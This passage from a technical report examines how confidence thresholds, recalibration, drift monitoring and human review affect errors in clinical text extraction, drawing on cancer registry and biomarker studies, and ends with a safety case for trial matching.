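A hospital can reduce the work by sampling only the notes without an extraction. Suppose the software correctly finds a HER2 result in 2,900 of 10,000 oncology notes, extracts only false results from 100, and finds nothing in 7,000. Reviewers read 200 of the 7,000 and find a missed result in four, or 2%. At that rate, the 7,000 notes would contain about 140 missed results, and recall would be 2,900 / 3,040, or about 95%, counting each note once and ignoring the 100 with only false extractions. Because the sample has just four missed results, the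 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 89 to 99%. The hospital would have to read more notes to claim with confidence that recall is above 90%.

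## Do the scores hold up in another hospital or at larger scale?

A hospital that adopts an extractor often adopts its threshold too. If that threshold was chosen using another hospital's notes, the error rate may differ on the new notes. The new hospital's template might print "ER / PR / HER2" on every breast clinic letter, even for patients who haven't had the tests. Its doctors may use shorthand that never appeared in the training notes, and the extractor may mislabel or miss a drug approved since training. Such differences between old and new text are called distribution shift.

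In all these examples, the scores change. The error rate can also rise when the scores behave exactly as before, if a smaller share of the new candidates are true entities.

### The same filter with fewer true candidates

Suppose a filter accepts 95% of the true biomarkers a model proposes and 5% of the false ones. The table shows what it accepts from 1,000 candidates.

| True candidates | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | Precision |
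|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

A hospital could move down this table just by running a breast clinic's extractor on admission notes, where "ER" usually means emergency room.

If only the share of true candidates has changed, the scores are easy to correct. A calibrated score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. When the share of true candidates falls from a half (odds of 1) to a tenth (odds of 1/9), those odds fall to 19/9, or about 2.1 to 1, and the score should be 0.68. To keep a 95% chance of being right, the hospital would have to raise its threshold on the uncorrected scores to 0.994. In Platt scaling, this correction changes only the constant b, so statisticians call it intercept recalibration. *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information in Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* suggests it for when an outcome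 has become more or less common, but cautions that each new setting would need its own test.

The correction assumes that true candidates still score like the old true ones and false candidates like the old false ones. That is doubtful for admission notes, because their false candidates are different words in different sentences.

### PPI-BioBERT: from 100% precision to 34%

*Large-scale protein-protein post-translational modification extraction with distant supervision and confidence calibrated BioBERT* (Elangovan, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested a strict confidence filter on a small dataset and then on most of the biomedical literature. The system, PPI-BioBERT, reads a paper's abstract and decides whether it describes one protein chemically modifying another, for example by adding a phosphate group (phosphorylation). The labels came from a database of known interactions. After cleaning,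 the dataset had 279 positive protein pairs and about 1,580 negative ones, split into training, validation and test sets.

The team trained ten copies of BioBERT on the same data, with random dropout making each copy slightly different. For each prediction, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten confidence scores. The filter kept a prediction only if its mean was above the training-data median for that type of modification and its standard deviation was below the corresponding median. Each type needed its own cutoffs because confidence depended on how common the type was in training. Confidence never reached 0.6 for acetylation, which made up less than 1% of the training samples.

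The system made 31 positive predictions on the test set, and 58% matched the labels. Elangovan and colleagues report that the filter kept six of them (19%), all of them correct. Their published list has nine test predictions because it also includes three that the database had labelled negative but the team judged correct after reading the abstracts.

The team then ran the system on 18 million abstracts. It made 1.6 million positive predictions, of which the filter kept 5,708. The team checked up to 30 of each type by hand, and only 28 of the 83 checked (33.7%) were right.

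| Modification | Kept by the filter | Checked | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorylation | 5,654 | 30 | 6 |
| Dephosphorylation | 29 | 29 | 11 |
| Methylation | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Ubiquitination | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Acetylation | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The true precision was probably even lower. Phosphorylation accounts for 99% of the predictions that the filter kept but only 36% of those checked, and only 20% of the checked phosphorylation predictions were correct. Weighting each type by its volume gives an overall precision of about 20%, or roughly 1,150 correct predictions instead of the 1,900 that Elangovan and colleagues estimate. Because only 30 phosphorylation predictions were checked, the 95% confidence interval for their precision is wide, from about 10 to 37%.

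Keeping only predictions that came from at least two abstracts improved precision. Of the 1,664 predictions left, 34 were checked and 20 (58.8%) were right. For phosphorylation alone, precision rose from 20% to 53%.

### Why the filter failed

Elangovan and colleagues attribute these errors to shallow learning. In 37 of the 53 clear errors, the abstract didn't describe the predicted relationship, while only six errors came from the step that recognizes protein names. The abstracts behind the accepted predictions closely resembled the training abstracts and were full of words such as "kinase" and "phosphorylation". So the models had learned to identify abstracts on the right topic, but often not which proteins were involved. For example, one abstract described phosphorylation caused by a mutated gene, FLT3, in cells that depend on another protein, IL3, and the system reported a phosphorylation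 link between FLT3 and IL3.

All ten models learned from the same pairs, so they could all use this shortcut and still pass the low-spread test. The team argues that training needs more varied negative examples.

A lower share of true pairs in the large run may also have contributed. About 16% of the test pairs were positive, and every test abstract came from a paper that database curators had selected. In the large run, the software tried every possible pair of proteins in every abstract, so true pairs were probably much rarer. The filter let through none of the roughly 290 unrelated pairs in the test set, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of 1%. If one pair in 100 were true, and the filter kept 15% of true pairs and 1% of false ones, its precision would be only 13%. Nobody knows the share of true pairs across the 18 million abstracts, so the two explanations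 can't be separated.

The 34% figure does not predict how clinical NER will perform, because working out how two proteins are related is harder than finding a drug name, the models had only 189 positive training pairs, and research abstracts differ from clinic letters. The weakness of the original test is more relevant to a hospital. Even nine correct predictions out of nine are compatible with a true error rate of 28%, so "100% precision" is not strong evidence.

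### MedBayes-Lite: safer mostly because it answers less

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025), in *MedBayes-Lite*, measured confidence under distribution shift directly, but on multiple-choice medical exams, not entity extraction or patient records. Their method averages 15 Monte Carlo dropout passes, applies temperature scaling and defers low-confidence answers. They tested models trained on one exam collection, MedMCQA, with questions in the style of the United States licensing exam.

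The table gives results for PubMedBERT, a BERT model trained on biomedical papers, at a confidence threshold of 0.7. Each cell shows the share of questions accepted, then the share of accepted answers that were right.

| Method | Familiar exam | Unfamiliar exam |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54%, 57% | 54%, 44% |
| Temperature scaling | 22%, 72% | 11%, 58% |
| MedBayes-Lite | 10%, 82% | 2.6%, 54% |

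Without correction, the model accepted the same share of questions on both exams, but its accepted answers were much less accurate on the unfamiliar one. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.255 to 0.325, compared with a rise from 0.030 to 0.055 with MedBayes-Lite.

Hossain and colleagues emphasize harmful errors, which they define as wrong answers to high-severity questions with a confidence of at least 0.8. On the unfamiliar exam, these fell from about 21% to 0.2%, though temperature scaling alone cut them to 1.5%. But at the 0.7 threshold, the system answered only about 25 of the 973 questions, and nearly half of those answers were wrong. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge the loss of coverage and find that the method doesn't improve the ranking of answers. Their results therefore support deferring more cases on unfamiliar text, but give no evidence that the cases still accepted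 are reliable.

### What tests on clinical text show

Published tests of clinical extraction in new settings mostly report F1. *A textual dataset of de-identified health records in Spanish and Catalan* trained models on published case reports and tested them on hospital records. F1 for identifying details such as names fell from 0.961 to 0.811, and training on the hospital's own records brought it back to 0.954. F1 for drugs fell only from 0.913 to 0.895, probably because drug names vary less between documents. *Enhancing and Not Replacing Clinical Expertise* found that performance on colonoscopy reports dropped markedly when a model trained only on real or only on synthetic text was tested on the other kind.

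Performance can also fall over time within one setting. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that performed worse in a three-month silent run on 884 new notes than in tests on older notes. The study attributes the drop to changes in documentation and patient mix.

These results show that accuracy can drop, but not whether confidence drops with it. If it does, the threshold sends more cases to review and the accepted ones may stay reliable. Evidence on this is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence Applications for Automated Data Extraction and Secondary Use*, a review of urological cancer studies, found that 86% had tested their systems only on data from the same source, and it lists calibration as another gap. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) found its models well calibrated, with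 ECEs of 0.022 and 0.026, but all the pathology reports came from one centre and covered one cancer site.

The most direct evidence on a token classifier comes from finance. When Zheng and colleagues moved their BERT tagger away from familiar financial text, the AUROC of its confidence scores fell from 0.922 to 0.633 on other news and 0.615 on tweets, not far above random ranking. They also measured a small language model's confidence by how often its repeated runs agreed. On the unfamiliar text, accuracy fell rather than rose in the group with the highest agreement.

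Hashimoto and colleagues found a milder problem, described earlier: calibration failed on web text, but the scores still ranked predictions correctly enough to be useful. Choosing a new threshold fixes most of that problem, but it is not enough when the ranking also fails, as it did for biomarkers when Jiwani and colleagues applied a softmax threshold to MIMIC-III.

A threshold set on one dataset sometimes works on another. *CARE* (2026) transferred thresholds for detecting omissions in medical summaries from one dataset to another. Of 20 transfers, 19 stayed within a 15% limit and the other reached 15.5%. The thresholds had started well below the limit, which left room for performance to worsen. This margin requires extra review, and the statistical guarantee no longer applies after a transfer, so *CARE* still recommends recalibration.

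### Recalibrating on local notes

A hospital can label some of its own extractions and use them to fit a new correction, which works very well under favourable conditions. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) used 30% of a collection of clinical extractions to recalibrate an open language model and tested it on the rest. ECE fell from 0.048 to 0.033 with temperature scaling and to 0.002 with isotonic regression. In *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026), temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a GLiNER model on news from 0.45 to 0.28, which is still a large error.

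The choice of method matters more when there are few local labels. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) compared ways of estimating how often image-reading models would agree with the reference labels at a new institution. One model's accuracy differed by 37 points between institutions. With 200 local labels, its calibration error was 0.366 for a single pooled rate, 0.209 for HD-Cal (a more structured method) and 0.078 for a Beta–Binomial estimate (a standard way of updating a rate from counts). For another model, with a gap of about 11 points, HD-Cal was worse than the pooled rate (0.224 against 0.113). HD-Cal's correction had a fixed strength, so it was too weak when the gap was large and too strong when it was small.

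The hospital must also allow for chance variation when it sets the new threshold. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images and found that thresholds chosen without this allowance led to error rates above a 20% limit in 14 of 36 cases.

Recalibration doesn't make the model more accurate. Over ten years, *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models that predicted death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, recalibrating each one when monitoring detected a problem. The readmission model needed six updates and regained its accuracy. The other two stayed calibrated, but their accuracy did not recover. In an extraction system, a similar decline would lengthen the review queue, because more of the corrected scores would fall below the threshold. The hospital would then need to retrain the model on local notes.

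### Checking a random sample of accepted extractions

Checking a random sample of the output a system accepts is the most direct test of that output, because the sample can include errors the system was confident about. *Who labels best?* reports an audit of 400 fields that a rule-based program had extracted from CT reports and accepted. The auditors confirmed no errors, which puts the true error rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence if the fields are independent. All the reports used one template, so the result doesn't cover hospitals that use a different one.

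A sample like this can miss errors in rare entity types. If HER2 results make up 2% of accepted extractions, 300 checks will include about six of them. Even if a quarter of all accepted HER2 results were wrong, there would be an 18% chance that all six were right. The hospital can sample each entity type separately, but it then has to weight the results by volume, as the PPI-BioBERT figures show. Sampling accepted extractions also can't reveal missed entities, and it finds errors only after they have entered the database.

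### Alarms that need no labels

Software can monitor the scores and the review queue every day without labelled data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* used label-free monitoring for models that predict patient outcomes at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitoring detected shifts linked to patient demographics, hospital type, admission source and laboratory tests. Retraining the models when it detected a shift improved their performance during the COVID-19 pandemic.

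*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists several kinds of alarm, including changes in the distribution of predictions and CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations over time. Suppose a system normally defers 200 of 1,000 extractions a day, and a new template raises this to 215. The daily count varies by about 13 through chance alone, so one day at 215 doesn't show that anything has changed. A CUSUM chart can add each day's count minus 207.5 to a running total, which resets to zero whenever it would become negative. With the new template, the total grows by 7.5 a day on average and reaches an alarm limit of 60 after about eight days.

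An alarm may also go off for a harmless reason, such as a new oncology clinic that sends more notes. A more serious problem is an alarm that doesn't go off when accuracy falls. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the uncorrected model deferred 46% of questions on both exams, so an alarm on review volume would have missed the drop in accuracy. Altering the numbers in exam questions also barely changed their full system's confidence, which is worrying for extractions that contain numbers, such as "HER2 3+". For PPI-BioBERT, a volume alarm would have worked, because the share of predictions that passed the filter fell from 19% on the test set to 0.4% in the large run. But a hospital might have taken that drop as a sign that the filter was correctly rejecting doubtful predictions.

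Confident errors can even make the scores look better. Suppose the system accepts 800 extractions a day, eight of them wrong, and the hospital starts feeding it admission notes. Each day, these notes add 50 mentions of "ER" meaning emergency room, which the system labels as biomarkers with scores of 0.999. The review queue doesn't grow and the average score rises, but the error rate among accepted extractions goes from 1% to 6.8%. Counting extractions by string and note type would reveal the jump in "ER". The same counts could also expose some missed entities, for instance if a new template caused the system to miss HER2 results in one clinic's notes.

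## What do human reviewers add, and where do they fail?

Human reviewers disagree with each other, tend to keep prefilled answers, and overlook errors in long queues. The cost rule and most of the examples so far assumed instead that the reviewer is always right. How much these problems matter depends partly on which cases the software sends for review. Cancer registries in the United States are a large working example.

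### Cancer registries that code a quarter of their reports automatically

SEER, a programme of the US National Cancer Institute, collects data from registries that cover about 48% of the country's population. Registrars read pathology reports and enter standard codes for the organ where the tumour started (70 codes), the part of that organ (324), the side of the body (7) and the histology (over 600). The registries' software assigns these codes to a whole report and doesn't mark entities within it, so its results are only indirect evidence about routing single spans such as "HER2 3+" to human review.

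The software uses an abstaining classifier, a network with an extra output for deferring a case to a person. The training loss balances a penalty for wrong codes against a penalty for abstaining. Engineers have to retrain the network to change the target accuracy.

Peluso, Danciu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification*, tested four confidence scores that need no retraining. Three use the probabilities directly: the top probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, and the top probability divided by the entropy. The fourth compares how often right and wrong predictions receive a given score. If 90% of predictions are right, but a score near 0.8 is three times as common among wrong predictions as among right ones, a prediction with that score has a 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 3) = 0.75 chance of being right.

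Peluso and colleagues trained their models on 1.86 million reports from five registries and tested them on 371,820 newer reports from the same registries. They aimed for 97% accuracy, which they describe as close to the registrars' own level. No model reached it on any of the four codes without abstaining. With thresholds set on validation data, accuracy on the newer reports exceeded 97%, but the models coded only 31.1% of reports for histology and 40.3% for the part of the organ, and abstained on the rest.

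A second test matched the scores to the accuracy that the abstaining classifier had selected. The table gives the results for the part of the organ.

| | Best score without retraining | Abstaining classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reports coded automatically | 138,949 (37.4%) | 134,152 (36.1%) |
| Accuracy on those reports | 98% | 98% |
| Different codes assigned | 132 of 312 | 108 of 312 |

The gain in coverage is small, so the main advantage of the simpler scores is that a registry can change the target without retraining. The simpler scores also covered more of the rarer codes, though even the best score left 180 of the 312 codes entirely to registrars. On reports from California and New Mexico, which supplied no training data, the best score that met the 97% target again kept more reports than the abstaining classifier did.

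According to Peluso and colleagues, the coding software was in production in 13 registries and processed more than 3 million reports a year. Slides from the National Cancer Institute, apparently from 2024, list 19 registries, with 23 to 27% of reports coded automatically at over 98% accuracy, saving about 14,000 hours of work a year. If the software codes a quarter of 3 million reports, it saves about 67 seconds for each one it codes. That is plausible, although the two sources count different numbers of registries. The slides give no method for measuring the accuracy or the hours.

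The slides also set a goal of coding 50% of reports automatically by the end of 2024. *Global Explainability of A Deep Abstaining Classifier for Cancer Pathology Reports* (2026) describes the abstaining classifier as still in use and finds that, when required to be 97% accurate on histology, it classifies only 22% of reports, mostly common and unambiguous ones.

That study traces the histology errors to closely related codes, wrong labels, conflicting evidence and reports with too little information. A registrar who reads the same report can help with closely related codes but can't supply missing information. That information may be in another document, because the registries' codes describe tumours and one tumour often has several reports. Undated slides from SEER mention work on a version that considers the whole case, which should increase the share of reports coded automatically.

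### CLUES and the perfect reviewer

Published results for systems that combine software with human review often depend on how the evaluation treats the reviewer. *Confidence-linked and uncertainty-based staged framework for phenotype validation using large language models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUES, a system to help with chart review. It classifies stroke-related hospital stays from imaging reports, using data from 24 Korean hospitals.

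Language models first classify each case from a prompt alone, and the software averages their answers. Cases with high entropy go to a second stage, where the prompt also includes similar cases that were easy to classify in the first stage. Cases that are still uncertain after the second stage go to manual chart review. The test set had 1,072 cases.

| Outcome | Cases | Weighted F1 of the models' answers |
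|---|---|---|
| Accepted at the first stage | 507 | 0.94 |
| Accepted at the second stage | 280 | 0.82 |
| Left for manual review | 285 | 0.58 |

The confidence values separated easy cases from hard ones well. F1 for the whole test set rose from 0.840 after the first stage to 0.878 after the second and 0.955 after manual review. Lee and colleagues say that CLUES reduced manual review by 75%, but the reduction calculated from the counts is 73.4%, since 787 of the 1,072 cases needed no review.

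The final step seems to treat the reviewer as perfect. If we treat F1 as a rough measure of accuracy, about 30 of the cases accepted at the first stage were wrong, as were about 50 at the second. Even if the reviewer got all 285 remaining cases right, overall accuracy would be about 0.925, below the published 0.955. This check is rough, because F1 scores don't average exactly across groups and the same calculation also comes out too low for the earlier stages, but it leaves no room for reviewer errors. Lee and colleagues measured performance against physicians' labels, and the most likely explanation is that they used those labels in place of manual review. A reviewer who got one in ten of the 285 cases wrong would add about 28 errors and lower the final figure to about 0.93.

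The second stage saved 280 reviews but let through about 50 errors, or one for every five or six reviews saved. If a hospital considers one error as bad as 50 extra reviews, it would do better to send all 565 uncertain cases straight to physicians.

### Experts who disagree about the same report

*In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Kentucky's cancer registry, measured how far trained staff differ. The researchers trained a model to decide whether a pathology report describes a cancer the registry must record. The model's training labels came from routine work, in which one specialist sorts each report quickly and tries not to miss any possible case.

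To check such labels, the team drew 300 reports labelled reportable and 300 labelled non-reportable. Two other specialists read each report in full and classified it independently, and a third settled their disagreements. One marked 247 reports as reportable and the other marked 219, so they disagreed on at least 28 of the 600 reports (4.7%). The true number may be higher because opposite disagreements cancel out in the totals. The final count was 239, so the second specialist differed from the final label on at least 20 reports (3.3%). Choosing among more than 600 histology codes should be harder than answering a yes-or-no question about a single document, so a 97% accuracy rate for registrars looks optimistic.

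The final review overturned 62 of the 300 "reportable" labels and only one of the 300 "non-reportable" ones. This doesn't mean the original staff were careless, because 56 of the 62 reports had been labelled "Needs Review", which Hands and colleagues counted as reportable although it only calls for a second look. Labels from a fast first pass can suit their original purpose but still be too inaccurate for training or testing a model.

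The model learned the same pattern, classifying 61 of those 62 reports as reportable, and all 61 count as correct against the original labels. The labels also made the model look worse in some cases. When the team reread 30 reports that the model had supposedly missed, 26 contained no reportable finding.

The remedy for disagreement between reviewers depends on its cause. If one registrar records a borderline skin condition and another doesn't, a clearer rule can settle it. If the report itself is ambiguous, the disagreement reveals a real problem, which a third person's vote may only hide. The 11% disagreement between the two doctors in Kocaman and colleagues' study could include either kind.

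### Keeping the answer that is already on the screen

The Kentucky readers classified whole reports from the text, whereas a reviewer of deferred extractions usually sees the software's answer first. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In a randomized experiment it describes, 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as AI-generated when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

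A hospital can control how much effort it takes to correct a label. In many annotation tools, accepting "ER" as a biomarker takes one click, while correcting it means deleting the span, choosing a new type and perhaps redrawing the boundaries. A tired reviewer therefore has a reason to accept the label even in "admitted to ER", where "ER" means the emergency room.

Automation bias can also lead reviewers to miss entities that the software didn't highlight. In aviation and other monitoring tasks, according to the same report, people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. A reviewer checking three highlighted biomarkers in a pathology report may therefore miss a fourth that they would have found without the highlights.

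*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested language-model suggestions on subjective labelling tasks. People often kept the suggestions, and checking them one at a time was no faster than labelling without them. People are easier to sway on a subjective label than on a drug name, so the effect may be smaller in clinical extraction. The timing result is still a reason to measure review time directly. RadAnnotate estimated a saving of two minutes per report without doing so.

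The study also warns that labels made this way inflate a model's measured performance. Suppose a hospital defers 100 extractions, 30 of them wrong, and its reviewers keep 10 of the wrong ones. The records will show that the model was right 80 times, although it was right only 70 times. If an engineer then recalibrates the model's scores on these records, the scores will rise, more extractions will pass the threshold, and fewer errors will reach a reviewer.

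Counting reviewers' corrections doesn't show whether the model's output influenced their judgment. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a tool for judging the reliability of clinical trials, in which experts can change any part of a language model's output. The tool can count their changes, but the paper acknowledges that seeing the output may still have influenced the answers they left alone. A correction rate of 5% could mean that the model is accurate or that reviewers accept its output too readily.

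### Long queues and rare errors

A filter that misses few cases usually sends reviewers many false alarms. Hands and colleagues tried three ways of weighting the training data, two of which favoured catching reportable cancers. The table uses the original labels of about 418,000 test reports.

| Weighting | Reportable reports missed | Non-reportable reports flagged | False alarms among flagged reports |
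|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.4% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| 15 to 1 | 0.3% | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| 30 to 1 | 0.2% | 12.8% | 17.9% |

Moving from no weighting to 15 to 1 finds about 3,200 more reportable reports but produces about 20,000 more false alarms, or about six for each additional report found. The next step in weighting produces roughly 50 false alarms for each additional report, though rounding makes that figure uncertain. The team chose 15 to 1 because it wanted the fewest missed cases while flagging under 10% of non-reportable reports. The registry's existing model, which came from Seattle, flagged 18.3% of them.

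The real share of false alarms is probably higher than the table suggests. If a fifth of the "reportable" labels are wrong, as in the audited sample, about 31% of the reports flagged at 15 to 1 contain nothing to record.

False alarms take time and may also make reviewers less careful. In the earlier invented table of 1,000 extractions, a threshold of 0.95 defers 250 extractions, of which 70 (28%) are wrong. A threshold of 0.99 defers 600, of which 78 (13%) are wrong. Suppose the reviewer catches 95% of the errors in the shorter queue but only 85% in the longer one. At 0.95, 10 errors pass without review and the reviewer misses three or four. At 0.99, two pass without review and the reviewer misses about 12. About 14 errors remain at either threshold, so the extra 350 reviews don't reduce the total.

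When errors are rare, inattention is also hard to detect. If 2% of the extractions in a queue are wrong, a reviewer who approves all of them without reading is right 98% of the time. The hospital can test for this by adding extractions it knows are wrong. If the reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. Adding extractions known to be correct shows how often the reviewer rejects correct ones. The planted errors should look like real ones, since a reviewer who spots an absurd error may still miss "met" labelled as a gene.

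### Lowering the threshold when reviewers make mistakes

If reviewers are wrong at a rate r, and their mistakes cost as much as the software's, a review costs C_r + r × C_e instead of C_r. Accepting an extraction with probability p of being right still costs (1 − p) × C_e on average, so it is now cheaper when

p > 1 − r − C_r / C_e

When one error counted as much as 50 reviews and the reviewer was perfect, the threshold was 0.98. With a 2% reviewer error rate, it falls to 1 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.96. The table applies this to the same invented extractions, again with losses measured in reviews.

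| Threshold | Reviews | Errors accepted by the software | Errors by the reviewer | Total cost, perfect reviewer | Total cost, 2% reviewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 28 | 2 | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| 0.95 | 250 | 10 | 5 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 0.98 | 400 | 5 | 8 | 650 | 1,050 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 2 | 12 | 700 | 1,300 |

The row with the lowest cost changes from 0.98 to 0.95, the row closest to the new threshold. At 0.98, the reviewer would introduce or leave more errors than the software accepts.

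The formula assumes that reviewers are equally likely to make a mistake on correct and incorrect extractions. But automation bias makes reviewers keep incorrect extractions and gives them no reason to change correct ones. Suppose a reviewer keeps 30% of the incorrect extractions and never changes a correct one. Each review then prevents only 70% of the expected error, and the threshold becomes 1 − 0.02 / 0.70, or about 0.97, which is close to the original 0.98. At 0.98, the software accepts five errors and the reviewer misses 22 or 23 of the 75 in the queue, so the database ends up with about 27 errors instead of five. Changing the threshold can't fix this, and the hospital would gain more by changing how reviewers work.

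Reviewers can also introduce errors by changing correct extractions. Near the threshold, about 98 of every 100 deferred extractions are right, so a reviewer who wrongly changes 2% of the correct ones does about as much harm as the two real errors could have. Reviewers are more likely to make these mistakes when the annotation rules are unclear, for instance about whether "3+" belongs to the HER2 entity.

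### Learning to defer

Using a single rate r assumes the reviewer is equally good at everything. A pathologist may be nearly perfect on receptor results but unsure about another department's shorthand. Learning to defer accounts for this by sending a case to a person only when the person is more likely to be right than the model. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the approach in 2018, and in 2020 Mozannar and Sontag gave a training loss that leads to the best deferral rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

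Their network has one output for each label and one for "defer", and a softmax turns all of them into shares q that add up to 1. For a training example with correct label y, the loss is

loss = −log q(y) − c × log q(defer)

where c is 1 if the person labelled that example correctly and 0 if not. Training therefore increases the "defer" share on the kinds of case that the person gets right. With ideal training, each label's share is proportional to its probability, and the "defer" share is proportional to the person's chance of being right.

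Suppose "PR" has a 0.70 chance of being a biomarker and a 0.30 chance of meaning partial response, and the reviewer is right about such cases 95% of the time. Dividing each number by their sum, 1.95, gives shares of 0.36 for biomarker, 0.15 for partial response and 0.49 for deferral. Deferral has the largest share, so the case goes to the reviewer. For "history of CP", the model may have only a 0.50 chance of being right, and so may a reviewer who sees only that line. Deferral then helps only if the reviewer can open the chart.

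The registries' classifier abstains when its own answer is doubtful and doesn't model the registrar in this way. This works well if registrars are good at the cases it finds hard. In one result on the National Cancer Institute's slides, a model that looked for metastasis in 5,389 reports was 90% accurate overall and 94% accurate after abstaining on 9% of them. These figures imply that it was right on only about half of the 485 reports it set aside, so even a mediocre reader could improve on it. But the model did worst on the "uncertain" category, finding only 19% of those reports, and a person may have trouble with them too.

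When review time matters, the model should defer only if the reviewer's accuracy advantage exceeds C_r / C_e. If an error costs as much as 50 reviews and the reviewer is 95% accurate on some type of extraction, the model should accept extractions of that type scoring above 0.93 and defer the rest. This is the adjusted cost rule with a separate reviewer accuracy r for each type of extraction.

The practical obstacle is getting training data, which must include both the reviewer's own answers and a more reliable reference. If the reviewer's answers are the reference, c is always 1 and the reviewer again looks perfect, as in CLUES. The Kentucky registry had over a million labelled reports, but the audit produced independent readings for only 600. A hospital with a few hundred double-read extractions could instead estimate an error rate for each entity type and set the thresholds from those rates.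 It would have to repeat the estimate when reviewers change or gain experience.

### What the reviewer should see

To interpret an ambiguous abbreviation, a reviewer needs at least the whole sentence and a quick way to open earlier notes. A reviewer who sees only a highlighted span is more likely to judge whether "ER" looks like a biomarker than what it means in the note. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, GPT-5.2 returned a supporting excerpt with each finding, plus an optional warning about ambiguity. An excerpt saves searching, but the model chooses it and may leave out nearby words such as "no evidence of" or "mother had", so the reviewer should see it in place in the note.

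The review screen should also state exactly what the reviewer is being asked to check. "Is this correct?" could refer to the entity's boundaries, its type or whether the patient has the condition. For "possible liver metastasis", the reviewer only has to confirm what the doctor wrote, including the word "possible".

To limit automation bias, reviewers can record their own answer before seeing the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling personal attributes in multilingual text, used this order to keep annotators' first judgements independent. Showing them the model's answer afterwards still helped, because they sometimes noticed examples they had overlooked. However, reviewers must then label each case themselves instead of checking the model's label, which may be too slow for every deferred mention of a body part but reasonable for HER2 results.

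An easier option is to hide the software's suggestion in a random 10% of cases. If reviewers disagree with the software in 30% of cases when its suggestion is hidden and 20% when it is visible, seeing the suggestion probably changes about one decision in ten. The comparison needs several hundred hidden cases to be reliable, but it measures the influence that *ROBoto2* could not detect by counting edits.

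When the screen shows a suggestion, rejecting it should take no more effort than accepting it. For "PR", the software could offer "progesterone receptor", "partial response" and "something else" as equal buttons, using the labels from a conformal prediction set where one is available. It may be better to leave out the confidence score, because a reviewer who sees 0.97 has a reason to accept without reading, and the score was 0.999 on "admitted to ER". A short reason for the deferral, such as "boundary unclear" or "two possible meanings", directs the reviewer's attention to the doubt without suggesting an answer.

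Reviewers also need a "can't tell from this note" button. Without one, they have to guess at ambiguous phrases such as "history of CP", and the guess enters the database as a verified fact. Cases marked this way can go to a second reader with access to the chart, or to the doctor who wrote the note.

Finally, reviewers' decisions need checking too, and software can help choose which ones to check. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* ran a language model three times on each claim in CIViC, an expert-maintained database of cancer mutations. If the result of any run differed from the experts' entry, the software flagged the claim. People then read the flagged claims and a random sample of unflagged ones. A hospital could do the same with reviewed extractions. The random sample is essential because a model that makes the same mistakes as the reviewers, as Kentucky's did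 on 61 of 62 reports, will not flag them.

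## What would a safety case for routing have to show?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The measured errors of the model and the reviewers are part of that evidence, but safety also depends on what people do with the output and what happens when it is wrong. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that the analysis behind a safety case covers the hazards, their possible effect on patients, the controls that reduce them and the risk that remains.

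A safety case begins with a claim about what is safe, where and for whom. The argument breaks that claim into smaller, testable claims, and the evidence is the results of testing them. An F1 score of 0.93 is evidence, but it doesn't support a claim about safety without an explanation of what the errors would do. "A clinician reviews uncertain cases" is part of an argument, and it needs evidence about how many errors that clinician catches.

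### A biomarker extractor for trial matching

Suppose a hospital uses software to extract biomarkers from oncology notes and suggest patients to clinical trial recruiters. A nurse reads the original laboratory report before approaching anyone, and doctors can still refer patients themselves. The top claim might be that, in the hospital's breast and lung clinics, staff find at least as many eligible patients with the software as without it, and nobody enters a trial on the basis of an extracted result alone. The hospital can test both parts of this claim. The claim doesn't cover notes from other departments, such as admission notes.

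The harm from an error depends on what the trial is looking for:

| Error | Trial requires the biomarker | Trial excludes the biomarker |
|---|---|---|
| False biomarker | ineligible patient suggested | eligible patient passed over |
| Missed biomarker | eligible patient passed over | ineligible patient suggested |

The nurse can catch a wrong suggestion by reading the laboratory report, though the suggestion still wastes time and may raise a patient's hopes or lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Nobody rechecks a patient the software passes over, and that patient may lose the chance of a treatment. Either a false HER2-positive result or a missed one can cause the software to pass over a patient, so the nurse's check protects against only half of the errors in the table.

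The argument then needs a safeguard for each hazard, and evidence that the safeguard works:

| Hazard | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The software accepts a wrong biomarker | Review threshold, then the nurse's check | Error rate in a random sample of accepted extractions, for each biomarker |
| The software misses a biomarker | "No result found" counts as unknown, not negative | Full reading of notes that produced no extraction |
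| A reviewer makes a mistake | Second reader for HER2 results | Planted errors and double-read cases |
| A later step misreads a correct extraction | Source sentence shown beside each suggestion | Test of the whole chain, from note to suggestion |
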